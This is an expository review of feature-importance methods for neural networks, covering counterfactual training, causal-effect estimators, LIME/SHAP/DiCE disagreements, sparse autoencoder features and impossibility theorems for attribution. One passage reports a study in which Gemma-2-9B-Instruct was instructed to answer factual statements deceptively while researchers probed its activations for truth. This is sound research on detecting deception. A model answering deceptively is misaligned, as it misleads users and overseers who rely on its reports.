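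Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they had trained to classify text. They removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words at random and measured accuracy. Inserting the mask symbol and blocking the network's attention to the removed words preserved accuracy best. Drawing plausible replacements from a language model and averaging the predictions was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. However, accuracy is an imperfect test of how realistic the inputs are, because a plausible replacement word can change the meaning of a sentence so that the original label no longer fits.

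They then changed the training so that each batch included a second copy of every text, with the same label but with 50 to 95 per cent of its words removed at random. This "counterfactual training" lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods tested.

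Explanations became harder to find, however. On a data set of sentence pairs, a random search could find small sets of words that made an ordinary network slightly more confident, when only those words were kept, than the full text did. After counterfactual training, the best sets from the same search made the network 15.4 points less confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a network's confidence to an extreme, so the search's earlier success was partly an artefact.

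Counterfactual training produces a different network, so it cannot explain one that is already in use. Jethani and colleagues instead train a separate evaluator on incomplete inputs, which leaves the original network unchanged, but Hase and colleagues object that the evaluator may not reflect how that network works. Hase and colleagues also concede that their own training may not remove all influence of the random starting weights. If someone wants to know how an existing network responds to a specific change in a text, it is legitimate to test the network on the text with that change, even if the result is unlike its training data.

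### Estimating effects in the world

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, estimate which variables would change an outcome in the world, and they do so without a causal graph. For each variable they define the effect

τ = (E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]) / (standard deviation of Y)

where X has mean 0 and variance 1, and other variables respond to the change. FADO is itself a neural network, which they train as follows:

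1. A program draws a random causal model from one of 11 families, some of which include hidden causes.
2. It generates a table of 512 rows from this model, without any interventions.
3. It calculates the true effect of every variable, which is possible because the causal model is known.
4. FADO receives only the table and predicts all the effects, and training reduces its squared error.

Training took 150,000 steps with eight tables each, or 1.2 million tables. FADO can then estimate effects from a new table in a single pass. Flaxman and colleagues compared its estimates with the true effects in 500 new simulated systems of each kind. The table shows the correlations for systems with five input variables:

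| Method | Linear, non-normal noise | Linear, normal noise | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| FADO | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| LiNGAM | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| SHAP | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Permutation importance | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

LiNGAM is an older method that infers a causal graph by assuming linear effects and non-normal noise. Flaxman and colleagues note that SHAP and permutation importance score poorly partly because they are designed to measure something else. The new systems also resembled the ones FADO was trained on.

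Simple cases show where the rankings differ. When the outcome causes the input, as when a model predicts infection from fever, the input's true effect on the outcome is zero. FADO estimated 0.00, while SHAP gave the input a score of 0.52 because the input helps predict the outcome. In a chain from X1 through X2 to the outcome, the true effect of X1 averaged 1.08. FADO estimated 0.56 and SHAP gave 0.08, since X1 adds little to the prediction once a model has X2. FADO's estimate is about half the true effect, and its designers recommend the method for ranking variables rather than measuring effects.

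FADO's rankings can also be wrong. In a real marketing experiment, a shop chose at random which customers received an e-mail and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column containing the outcome plus noise, which cannot affect visits. FADO and SHAP both ranked this column first, and FADO estimated the e-mail's effect as −0.01, while the effect in the experiment was 0.22. In a laboratory light tunnel, FADO ranked first a sensor that had no effect on the outcome. It did better on 124 randomised trials without added columns, where its estimates of the treatment effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results. CausalPFN, a method built to estimate treatment effects, reached 0.96.

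Some errors would remain even with unlimited data. If X and Y are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the data fit both "X causes Y", where τ is 1.2, and "Y causes X", where τ is 0. A method that gives both equal probability minimizes its expected squared error by estimating τ as their average, 0.6, which is wrong in either case. FADO's estimates approximate such averages, weighted by how often each kind of causal model appeared in training and how well it fits the table.

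Averaging can also change which input ranks first. In the running example, if a method weights the three arrangements of X1 and X2 equally, the average effect of a one-unit rise is 1.3 for X1, 1.3 for X2 and 1.5 for X3. X3 ranks first, although it has the largest effect in only one of the three arrangements.

As FADO defines it, τ can also miss an effect. If Y = X² plus noise, setting X to +1 or −1 gives the same expected outcome, so τ is zero even though X affects Y. Flaxman and colleagues looked for this pattern in 149 variables from five real data sets and found it in three.

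Even perfect estimates of τ would not show which input matters most to a particular network, because FADO receives only the data table, not the network. Two networks trained on the same table would get the same ranking, even if one used an input that the other ignored. In the broken-sensor example, a correct ranking by real-world effect would put A first if A causes the outcome, although the network never uses A. An analyst could replace the outcome column with the network's predictions, but the estimates would then measure how real changes affect those predictions, which can differ from how the network responds to an edited record.

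## Recorded disagreements over the top feature

The worked examples prove that a selection score and a counterfactual measure can rank different inputs first, but they don't show how often this happens on larger problems. Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, compared INVASE, the neural selector described earlier, with a score based on removing inputs. For five of twelve prediction targets, the two methods detected different inputs most reliably. But the published figures measure detection, so they don't show which input had the highest importance score.

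### Removing inputs or selecting them

IMEX stands for "Interaction-Based Model Explanation". Its main score is Static Correlation Power, or PCS:

PCS(i) = |prediction without i − prediction| / Σ |prediction without j − prediction|

The sum runs over all inputs, so the scores for one case add up to 1. If removing each of three inputs changes a prediction by 6, 3 and 1, their scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. PCS measures a change in the output rather than a loss of accuracy and uses no labels, so it belongs with the counterfactual measures. Massi does not state whether "removing" an input means blanking its entry or refitting the model without it. Refitting would bring PCS closer to leave-one-out importance.

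A second score, PCI, measures how far two inputs act jointly. It starts from

I(i, j) = |change without both − (change without i + change without j)|

and divides this by the total for all pairs that contain i or j. Massi extends the formula to larger sets but does not test it. The absolute values can produce an interaction where there is none. Suppose f = x1 − x2, both inputs equal 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. Removing either input changes the prediction by 1, and removing both leaves it unchanged, so I is 2 even though the inputs act separately.

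To test PCS, Massi generated three data sets with known relationships. They contained 2,000 records of shop purchases, 5,000 of online purchases and 6,000 of petrol stations. Some relationships were linear, some were inverse and some were if-then rules. Massi chose four columns from each data set as targets and trained XGBoost, a model that adds up many small decision trees, to predict each target from the other columns. The model Massi explained was therefore not a neural network, although INVASE itself uses neural networks. XGBoost's predictions accounted for between 56 per cent and more than 99.9 per cent of the variance in new data.

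Massi counted an input as detected in a case if its score was at least 20 per cent above an equal share. With six inputs, the threshold is 0.2. Massi then compared the detections with the known relationships in 100 cases and calculated an F1 score for each input. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true links that the method detects, and 1 is the best possible value. The top inputs by F1 differed for these targets:

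| Target | INVASE's top input (F1) | PCS's top input (F1) | PCS's F1 for INVASE's top input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional spending | Total spending (1.00) | Number of purchases (0.47) | 0.46 |
| Premium subscription | Annual purchases (0.73) | Average spending (0.63) | 0.39 |
| Annual purchases | Annual income (0.68) | Age (0.60) | 0.41 |
| Annual income | Average spending (0.51) | Premium subscription (0.51) | 0.47 |
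| Number of operators | Monthly revenue (0.91) | Number of pumps (0.79) | 0.48 |

For six other targets, the top input was the same. For the last, the age of shop customers, INVASE detected no relevant input. PCS ranked promotional spending and annual income first by narrow margins, which could easily be due to chance with only 100 cases. The other three margins are wider.

F1 is a poor substitute for a ranking. If two inputs had PCS scores of 0.79 and 0.21 in every case, both would always pass the threshold and could both have an F1 of 1. An input with no true link to the target has no correct detections, so its F1 is 0 even if a method gives it the highest score in every case. The results therefore cannot show whether either method ranked an irrelevant input first.

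Massi attributes the differences to PCS recovering more of the structure when inputs correlate and being more sensitive to weak and conditional links. Of the three inputs relevant to promotional spending, INVASE detected only total spending, without an error, while PCS detected all three about equally well. INVASE detected exactly one relevant input for nine of the twelve targets, and PCS did so for two. This fits INVASE's penalty on every additional input, because once it has selected one of a correlated group, the others add little. In 12 of the 13 instances where both methods detected the same relevant input, INVASE had the higher F1, so PCS was not more reliable in general. Massi suggests that the two methods may complement each other.

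### Credit, income and hospital data

Mothilal and colleagues made a larger comparison in 2021. They used the data sets Adult-Income and LendingClub, which have eight inputs each, and German-Credit, which has 20. For 200 test cases from each, they ranked the inputs by LIME, by SHAP, and by how often two counterfactual generators changed each input. The generators were DiCE and the older method by Wachter and colleagues.

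The largest reversal was on German-Credit. In 98 per cent of cases, the two inputs that DiCE changed most often were the number of loans a person already had at the bank and the number of people they had to support. LIME ranked these inputs 13th and 18th. The Wachter generator most often changed the credit amount, which LIME ranked 16th, so the two counterfactual methods also disagreed about the top input. The correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP was always below 0.25, and it was sometimes negative when DiCE generated more copies per case.

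The generator's settings could explain part of this reversal. Mothilal and colleagues report that their results held when they varied the weights on closeness and diversity, but the formula's relative weights for different inputs remain a possible cause.

On LendingClub the methods mostly agreed, because one input, the lender's grade for each loan, dominated. The grade already combines several facts about the borrower, including the credit score. LIME ranked it first in 98 per cent of cases and SHAP in 73 per cent, and it was also important by the counterfactual counts. On Adult-Income, LIME and SHAP had very similar average scores, but their rankings for individual people often differed. LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, while SHAP tended to rank occupation and race higher.

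Mothilal and colleagues also measured the necessity of each of the top three inputs by letting a generator change only that input. On German-Credit, none of the top three inputs had a necessity above 50 per cent, and many were below 30 per cent. When the generator could change the seventeen inputs outside the top three together, the prediction changed almost every time, but this result compares one input with seventeen. Necessity still usually fell from the first-ranked input to the third, so the rankings contained some information about it. The exception was LIME's second-ranked input on Adult-Income, which was usually education.

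Sufficiency was low even for the dominant loan grade. With DiCE, holding the grade fixed reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points. The Wachter generator gave higher figures on LendingClub, mainly because it often failed to find several different counterfactuals for the same person, which made the fixed input look more sufficient than it was.

LIME and SHAP are attribution methods. Unlike feature selection, they don't choose a small set of inputs that predicts the true label. The German-Credit result shows that two ways of explaining the same predictions can disagree sharply, but not which input a feature selector would have ranked first. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often feature selection and counterfactual measures disagree.

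The hospital case in the same paper comes closer to that comparison. A neural network with two hidden layers used 222 inputs to predict whether emergency patients would be admitted: 13 triage measurements, 9 demographic details and 200 yes-or-no entries for patients' complaints. Mothilal and colleagues trained it on about 252,000 records and compared the rankings on 200 new cases. Of the three groups of inputs, DiCE ranked the triage measurements highest, LIME ranked the complaints highest and SHAP ranked the demographic details highest.

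The choice of method could change a fairness audit. An auditor who used only LIME might conclude that the network relies mainly on patients' complaints, while one who saw the other two rankings would have reason to ask how it uses race, gender and insurance status. However, the group averages exaggerate some differences, because SHAP gave many complaints scores near zero and Mothilal and colleagues assigned all tied inputs the worst rank in the tie.

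The severity level that triage nurses give each patient was important by both a counterfactual count and a selection score, although the two came from different models. Changing the severity level often changed the network's prediction, and DiCE ranked it among the top ten inputs for more than 60 per cent of patients. LIME ranked it third for about 26 per cent of patients, which helps explain why changing LIME's third-ranked input produced almost twice as many valid counterfactuals as changing its first or second. An earlier team had selected inputs for a smaller XGBoost model by information gain, a score akin to mutual information, and the severity level was among their top three.

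### Neural selectors on data with known causes

Methods can agree on the wrong inputs. In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) tested selectors and attribution methods on data for which they knew which inputs were relevant. Some of the methods were neural networks that select inputs during training, some explained a network after training, and some used no neural network.

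Each of the five artificial data sets had 1,000 cases. Four of them contained two to six relevant inputs mixed with random ones, with up to 2,048 inputs in total. For a data set with p relevant inputs, a method's score was the share of them that it ranked in its top p.

The best method depended on the rule that generated the target. In one data set, a case was positive if two inputs, treated as coordinates, gave a point inside a ring. Random forests, TreeSHAP (SHAP for tree-based models) and mRMR ranked both relevant inputs in the top two, even among 2,048. mRMR ("minimum redundancy, maximum relevance") selects informative inputs that overlap little with each other. All the neural predictors performed close to chance with more than 32 inputs.

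When the target instead depended on whether one input was high and the other low, mRMR did badly even with few irrelevant inputs. Neither relevant input alone carries any information about the target, as with the two coins discussed earlier. LassoNet, a neural network that learns to use few inputs, found both relevant inputs among as many as 512 in total.

The fifth data set contained seven inputs that influenced the target, directly or through other variables. Counting the inputs that merely shared a cause with the target, 81 were predictive. The table shows how many of each kind some of the methods found:

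| Method | Causes found in the top 7 | Causes found in the top 14 | Predictive inputs found in the top 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 28.6% | 42.9% | 13.4% |
| Random forest | 21.4% | 40.5% | 12.8% |
| Mutual information | 14.3% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| LassoNet | 14.3% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Setting an input to zero | 14.3% | 14.3% | 9.1% |
| Shuffling an input | 11.9% | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| FSNet (a neural selector) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% |

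TreeSHAP found two of the seven causes on average, and most other methods found one. Passemiers and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly better than the others at separating causes from other correlated inputs. This is consistent with TreeSHAP finding more causes, because TreeSHAP also found more of the inputs that were merely predictive. Mutual information and setting inputs to zero scored the same for causes, but they may have found different ones.

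The benchmark compares every ranking with the process that generated the data, which is unfair to a method meant to explain a network. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) point out in an earlier version, *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, that a poorly fitted network may rely on irrelevant inputs, and any method that explains it will rank those inputs highly. Such a ranking describes the network correctly but lowers the method's score. The problem was serious here because many networks predicted little better than chance.

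The 2024 version also used 11 real data sets, where the researchers did not know the correct inputs, so they judged each method by how well a model could predict from the inputs that method selected. The random forest's own importance score had the best average rank, 6.3, while TreeSHAP averaged 14.0. Both scores described the same forest, but the sets of inputs they selected differed in predictive value. Differences in accuracy were small on most of these data sets, so the ranks exaggerate the gap.

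### Features inside language models

Researchers who study language models also must choose between scores based on association and scores based on intervention, but they apply them to variables inside the network. As a language model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these activations as combinations of thousands of variables, only a few of which are active at a time. In the rest of this discussion of language models, "feature" means one of these variables.

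A researcher may search for features whose activity accompanies a behaviour, then try to change the behaviour by steering, which adds more of a feature to the activations while the model runs. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether the features that stand out in the search also have the largest effects. They used four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and tasks such as naming capitals, copying patterns and doing arithmetic.

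For each task, a method called FDFI first selected candidate features from how their activity varied with the model's output. There were 28 pairs of a model and a task with at least two candidates. Guo and colleagues steered each candidate and recorded the change in the log-probability of the answer per unit of steering. They then counted how often three scores put the candidate with the largest effect first:

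- The FDFI statistic measures the strength of the evidence that a feature is associated with the output.
- The probe coefficient is the slope of a linear regression of the output on the feature's activity.
- Gradient attribution uses the network's own derivatives to predict what a very small intervention would do.

The size of the steering step mattered for gradient attribution but hardly for the other two:

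| Candidates ranked by | Step of 1 standard deviation | Step of 10 standard deviations | Step of the feature's maximum activity | Five times the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDFI statistic | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe coefficient | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient attribution | 28 | 17 | 16 | 5 |

Random choice would be right in 3.31 of the 28 pairs on average. If the pairs are independent, the standard deviation is at most 1.8, so the counts for FDFI are consistent with guessing. Gradient attribution's perfect result for small steps was nearly inevitable, because a derivative is the limit of the change per unit step as the steps shrink. Its decline for larger steps, to barely better than chance at five times the maximum activity, is more informative.

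FDFI may still be useful for finding influential features, because it had already chosen the candidates and these counts concern only the order within that group. Guo and colleagues describe the ranking analysis as post hoc because they decided on it after looking at other results.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the top-ranked of 39 candidates to zero raised the probability only to 0.353, while setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example partly because it favoured gradient attribution, so it is not evidence of how common such disagreements are.

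Part of the gap arises because the probe reads a feature's activity only at the last position in the text, whereas setting a feature to zero changes it at nearly every position. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable predicted effect when set to zero, but almost none according to the probe. Nearly all of these features were never active at the last position.

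Guo and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Ordinary text shows how the output varies over combinations of activity that occur, but an intervention may create a combination that never does. Observations alone then cannot determine the intervention's effect, as with the earlier networks whose two inputs were always equal. Anyone with access to the network can still compute its derivatives.

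In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to detect whether a statement is true. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature.

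The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, compared with 0.02 and 2.44 expected by chance. What the probe could read was therefore somewhat related to what the answer was sensitive to, but most of the top features differed.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer changed. They tried this with five random seeds and 16 features in each group:

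| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Chosen by a learned mask that uses alignment and activity | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's reading more than three times as much as the shared features, but changed only half as many answers. All the replies were still "True" or "False", so the changes did not come from a general breakdown. The gap was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Shared features then changed 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for features that ranked highly only for the probe.

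The weak result for the most sensitive features seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that gradients predicted interventions well, but the two groups used different scores. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient alone, while Guo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the size of the intervention. Removing a feature that is hardly ever active changes almost nothing, however sensitive the output is to it, as with a in the earlier example f = 10·a + b.

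Removing the shared features changed the model's answers but did not make it honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Most of the evidence comes from one model, one layer and one kind of task. Guo and colleagues covered four models but only one layer in each, and few of the selected features came from Llama. Neither study tested a language model released after 2024.

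### Telling a real difference from noise

Estimation error alone can make two methods name different top inputs. To check for this, an analyst can first compute a confidence set for each input's rank. The analyst calculates a confidence interval for the difference in scores between every pair of inputs, making the intervals wide enough to hold for all pairs at once. An input could rank first if no other input scores clearly higher. If A and B cannot be separated but both score clearly above C, then A and B could each rank first or second, and C can only rank third.

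For each method, the analyst identifies the inputs that could rank first given the measured noise. If no input could rank first under both methods, noise can't explain the disagreement. Setting each method's confidence level at 97.5 per cent keeps the chance of wrongly finding a disagreement below 5 per cent. With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs to compare, so many inputs that appear to rank first will turn out to be tied with others.

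The variation that the interval has to include depends on the question. If the question is about one trained network, the analyst should keep the same network and repeat the calculation with new samples of cases and new random draws in the method. If it is about which inputs a learning procedure tends to use, she also has to retrain the network.

Suppose feature A has an average score of 0.42 across ten trained networks, feature B has an average of 0.38, and the difference varies across networks with a standard deviation of 0.08. The 95 per cent interval for the average difference runs from −0.02 to 0.10, so the order is uncertain. With 40 networks and the same averages and standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.01 to 0.07, and A would be ahead. Even then, B could rank first in many networks.

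In a separate test, Guo and colleagues removed whole sets of features. The sets chosen by gradient attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by FDFI in 23 of 28 model-task pairs. When they resampled only the groups of prompts within each task, the interval for the average advantage ran from 0.36 to 0.60. When they also resampled the tasks, it ran from −0.18 to 1.44, which includes zero. Attribution was therefore better on these tasks, but the advantage might not carry over to others.

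Collecting more data does not remove all of the instability. Tiwari and colleagues examined another truth probe, a logistic regression, and varied how strongly its training penalised large weights. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98 and 100 per cent, but the number of its top 30 features shared with the unpenalised version's top 30 fell from 23 with a weak penalty to 18 and then 4 as the penalty grew. They left this probe out of their main analysis because its most important features depended on this arbitrary setting.

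Averaging over several networks is a common remedy. In one of their tests, Passemiers and colleagues retrained each network ten times on random samples of the training data and averaged the importance scores. This reduces the influence of any single training run, but the average may not describe any of the networks. In the earlier example with the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, suppose all ten networks give humidity a weight of 0.8. Five give Celsius a weight of 1 and ignore Fahrenheit, and the other five do the reverse. A temperature input has the largest effect in every network, but the average weights are 0.5 for each temperature and 0.8 for humidity, so humidity ranks first.

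## Whether importance is well defined in a trained network

A sceptic can use these disagreements to argue against the idea of feature importance. If importance were one quantity, sound methods would agree on the top input. They disagree even without estimation error, so importance is not one quantity. The sceptic may add that "this input matters most" is therefore neither true nor false.

### Testing the premises

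Methods can disagree even without estimation error. Rank noise may explain some recorded disagreements, but not those in the worked examples, where every score is exact. In the three-input example, X1 and X2 predict best alone, but X3 has the largest effect when edited.

Methods can also disagree when they all explain the same network. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, compared such methods on records from COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The methods often disagreed about the two most important inputs. Koenen and Wright attribute this mainly to differences in how the methods measure an effect, and less to differences in quality.

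The premise that sound methods would agree is harder to defend. Two people using an accurate tape measure and accurate scales can disagree about who is the largest person in a room, even though height and weight are both well defined. The sceptic's argument works only by switching between two meanings of "sound". If the word means that a method correctly calculates the quantity it was designed for, sound methods need not agree. They must agree if it means that a method correctly measures importance, but then the sceptic has to show that two disagreeing methods both do so, which requires knowing what importance is.

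The sceptic is still right that "importance" refers to several quantities, though each may have a definite value.

### What a complete question contains

Defenders of importance scores can reply that every measure is definite once its specification is complete. A full specification has up to seven parts, though some measures do not need all of them:

| Part of the specification | Some possible choices |
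|---|---|
| Function | One trained network, an average over several, the best possible model |
| Target | The true label, the network's output |
| Input distribution | The training data, one hospital's patients, cases similar to one patient |
| Intervention | None (observation only), an edit to the record, a change in the real variable |
| Contrast | A rise of one unit or one standard deviation, replacement by zero or by the average |
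| Loss | Squared error, absolute error, log-probability of the correct class |
| Averaging | Over one case, all cases, or all orders of adding the inputs |

For example, an analyst might raise X3 by one standard deviation in every training record, leave the other inputs unchanged, and average the absolute change in one network's output. Anyone who repeats this calculation will get the same number.

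Earlier examples showed that the function, the target, the input distribution and the intervention can each change which input ranks first. So can the contrast. In one of Koenen and Wright's simulations, the target is X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 plus noise, and the averages of X1 and X2 are 0 and 2. Suppose a network has learned this rule exactly and receives X1 = 1, X2 = 2 and zero for the other inputs. Compared with a baseline of zero for every input, X2 contributes 2 and X1 contributes 1. Compared with a baseline that sets each input to its average, X2 contributes nothing and X1 still contributes 1, so X1 ranks first. Gradients, which measure the response to a very small change, are equal for X1 and X2.

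The choice of loss can change the ranking when inputs differ in how often they affect the output. Suppose changing input A alters the output by 10 in one case out of 100 and has no effect in the others, while changing input B alters it by 0.5 in every case. B ranks first by average absolute change (0.5 against 0.1), but A ranks first by average squared change (1 against 0.25).

The sceptic can answer that people rarely supply these details. Someone who reads "income matters most" in a bank's report does not learn which contrast or loss the analyst used. Some of the choices depend on the reader's purpose. A rejected applicant needs to know about changes to her own record, and perhaps only about changes she can make. Other choices have no single correct answer. To compare the effect of age with that of income, the analyst must decide how many pounds correspond to one year. The analyst can equate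 one standard deviation of age with one of income, but the conversion then changes with the population. A removed pixel can become black, grey or the average of its neighbours, and nothing in the network's weights determines which to use.

Given this rejoinder, the plain claim is incomplete, but it can still be safe to make. If f = 3·X1 + X2, and the inputs are independent with equal variance, X1 ranks first whether inputs are compared as single predictors, by LOCO, by Shapley shares of the explained variance, or by one-unit edits. A reader who wrongly guesses which of these measures the analyst used will still be right about the top input.

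### Undefined, or not fixed by the data

"The data do not settle which input ranks first" is a different complaint from "there is no fact about which input ranks first". Suppose X1 and X2 are always exactly equal, and consider two networks:

| Network | Effect of raising X1 by one unit | Effect of raising X2 by one unit | Effect of raising X3 by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + X2 + 1.5·X3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
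| 2·X1 + 1.5·X3 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

The networks return the same output for every case that can occur, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Yet X3 ranks first in one network and X1 in the other. An analyst with access to either network can find its top input by editing three entries, but can't tell from the data alone which input a network trained on them would rely on most.

The training procedure may determine which weights the network learns when the data do not. A penalty on the sum of squared weights favours X1 + X2, because 1² + 1² is smaller than 2² + 0². A penalty on the sum of absolute weights, as in the Lasso, is the same for both. If an analyst trains with the squared penalty and finds that X3 is the most important input, that result depends on the penalty as well as the data.

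Some quantities are undefined here. For example, the average target among cases with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0 has no value, because there are no such cases. Both networks still return an output for such a record. If X3 is 0, the outputs are 1 and 2.

When X1 and X2 are nearly equal, the data can distinguish the two networks in principle but may not in practice. Suppose X1 and X2 each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, and the target is X1 + X2 + 1.5·X3 plus noise of variance 1. The networks' outputs differ by X1 − X2, which has variance 0.02. Their expected squared errors are therefore 1 and 1.02, and a few hundred test cases will often be too few to tell them apart.

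### Reliance across equally good models

Instead of choosing one of several equally good models, an analyst can report how much importance varies among them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how far a fixed model relies on an input by the ratio

model reliance = (expected error after scrambling the input) / (original expected error)

where scrambling is the shuffling used in permutation importance. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error. They then proceed as follows:

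1. The analyst chooses a family of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε.
2. She collects every model in the family whose expected error is at most ε above that of the reference model. This collection is called a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.
3. For each input, she finds the lowest and the highest reliance within the set. This range is the "model class reliance".

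In the example with X1 = X2, suppose that every input has variance 1, the target includes noise of variance 1, and the models are linear with weights of zero or more. The best models have weights on X1 and X2 that add up to 2 and a weight of 1.5 on X3. If the weight on X1 is w, scrambling X1 raises the error from 1 to 1 + 2w². Reliance on X1 therefore ranges from 1, when w = 0, to 9, when w = 2, and X2 has the same range. Reliance on X3 is 5.5 in all of these models. If the analyst also accepts models with errors up to 10 per cent above the minimum, reliance on X3 ranges from about 4.2 to 6.0, while reliance on X1 can still be as low as 1. Every good model in this family relies heavily on X3, but the data do not determine whether X3 ranks first.

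Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which scrambles an input only among cases with the same values of the other inputs. This version measures reliance on information that the other inputs lack and usually gives ranges closer to 1. In the example with two equal inputs, scrambling X1 among cases with the same X2 changes nothing, so conditional reliance on X1 is exactly 1 in every model.

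They applied the method to COMPAS, whose formula is secret, using public criminal records from Broward County, Florida. They looked for flexible models that predict the COMPAS score well and calculated how much such models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This assumes that at least one of the well-performing models relies on these inputs as much as COMPAS does. The conclusion doesn't show that the score is fair, since a score can depend on race without race being its dominant factor.

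Fisher and colleagues showed how to calculate the range for linear and kernel models, and described the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. Someone who has the network can calculate its reliance on an input directly. They need the range only if the network is secret, or if they want to know what any good model would have to use.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no single ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete across all the models in such a set. A faithful ranking matches the model's importance scores, a stable one stays the same after retraining, and a complete one orders every pair of inputs. Suppose a lender trains two equally accurate models, and income scores above the debt-to-income ratio in one but below it in the other. A single ranking that orders these two inputs cannot match both models. The analyst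 can give up faithfulness to one of the models, let the ranking change with the model, or report a tie.

The proof requires only that two such models exist. How strongly a model favours one of two equivalent inputs depends on the learning method. In Caraker and colleagues' idealised account of gradient boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, the favoured input's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between the two inputs. At a correlation of 0.9, this ratio is 5.3. For the Lasso the ratio is infinite, and for random forests it approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

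They report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties between equivalent inputs. Such an average need not describe any one of the networks, as the earlier temperature example showed. They accept that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model. The theorem concerns retraining, so it gives no reason to think that importance is undefined in one fixed network.

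### What an impossibility theorem rules out

A score can be definite and still fail to answer the question that a user brings to it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores for a case add up to the network's output for that case minus its average output over a baseline distribution.
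- Linearity: if the network is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score is the score it would receive from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The user wants to infer from an input's score how the output changes when that input moves within a given distance of its current value. For example, she might ask whether a higher income would raise her chance of getting a loan.

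The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must put some weight on nearby values outside the range that the user asks about. Second, the family of possible networks must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, meet the second assumption when the behaviour of interest is piecewise linear.

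Suppose the user tests whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. Specificity is the probability that she correctly answers "rises" for a rising network, and sensitivity is the probability that she correctly answers "falls" for a falling one, each in the worst case over the family. The theorem states that for every rule based only on the scores,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

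Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by showing that, for any local behaviour and any score, the family contains a network with both. They then take two networks in which the input has the same score, one rising and one falling. A rule based on scores must treat the two alike. If it answers "falls" with probability q, it is right with probability q for the falling network and 1 − q for the rising one, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

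A small example shows how the same score can accompany different behaviour. Let f = h(X1) + 0.5·X2, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero for both. Consider three versions of h, all with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1:

| Shape of h | Score of X1 | Score of X2 | Effect of slightly raising X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 per unit throughout | 1 | 0.5 | Output rises |
| Rises by 4 per unit up to 0.5, then falls by 2 per unit | 1 | 0.5 | Output falls |
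| Rises by 2 per unit up to 0.5, then stays level | 1 | 0.5 | None |

Every complete and linear method gives these scores and ranks X1 first. In the version that stays level, small changes to X1 have no effect, so X2 has the larger local effect.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so a method could still do well on typical networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the functions f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score at x = 1 disagrees with the direction of the function 25 to 50 per cent of the time.

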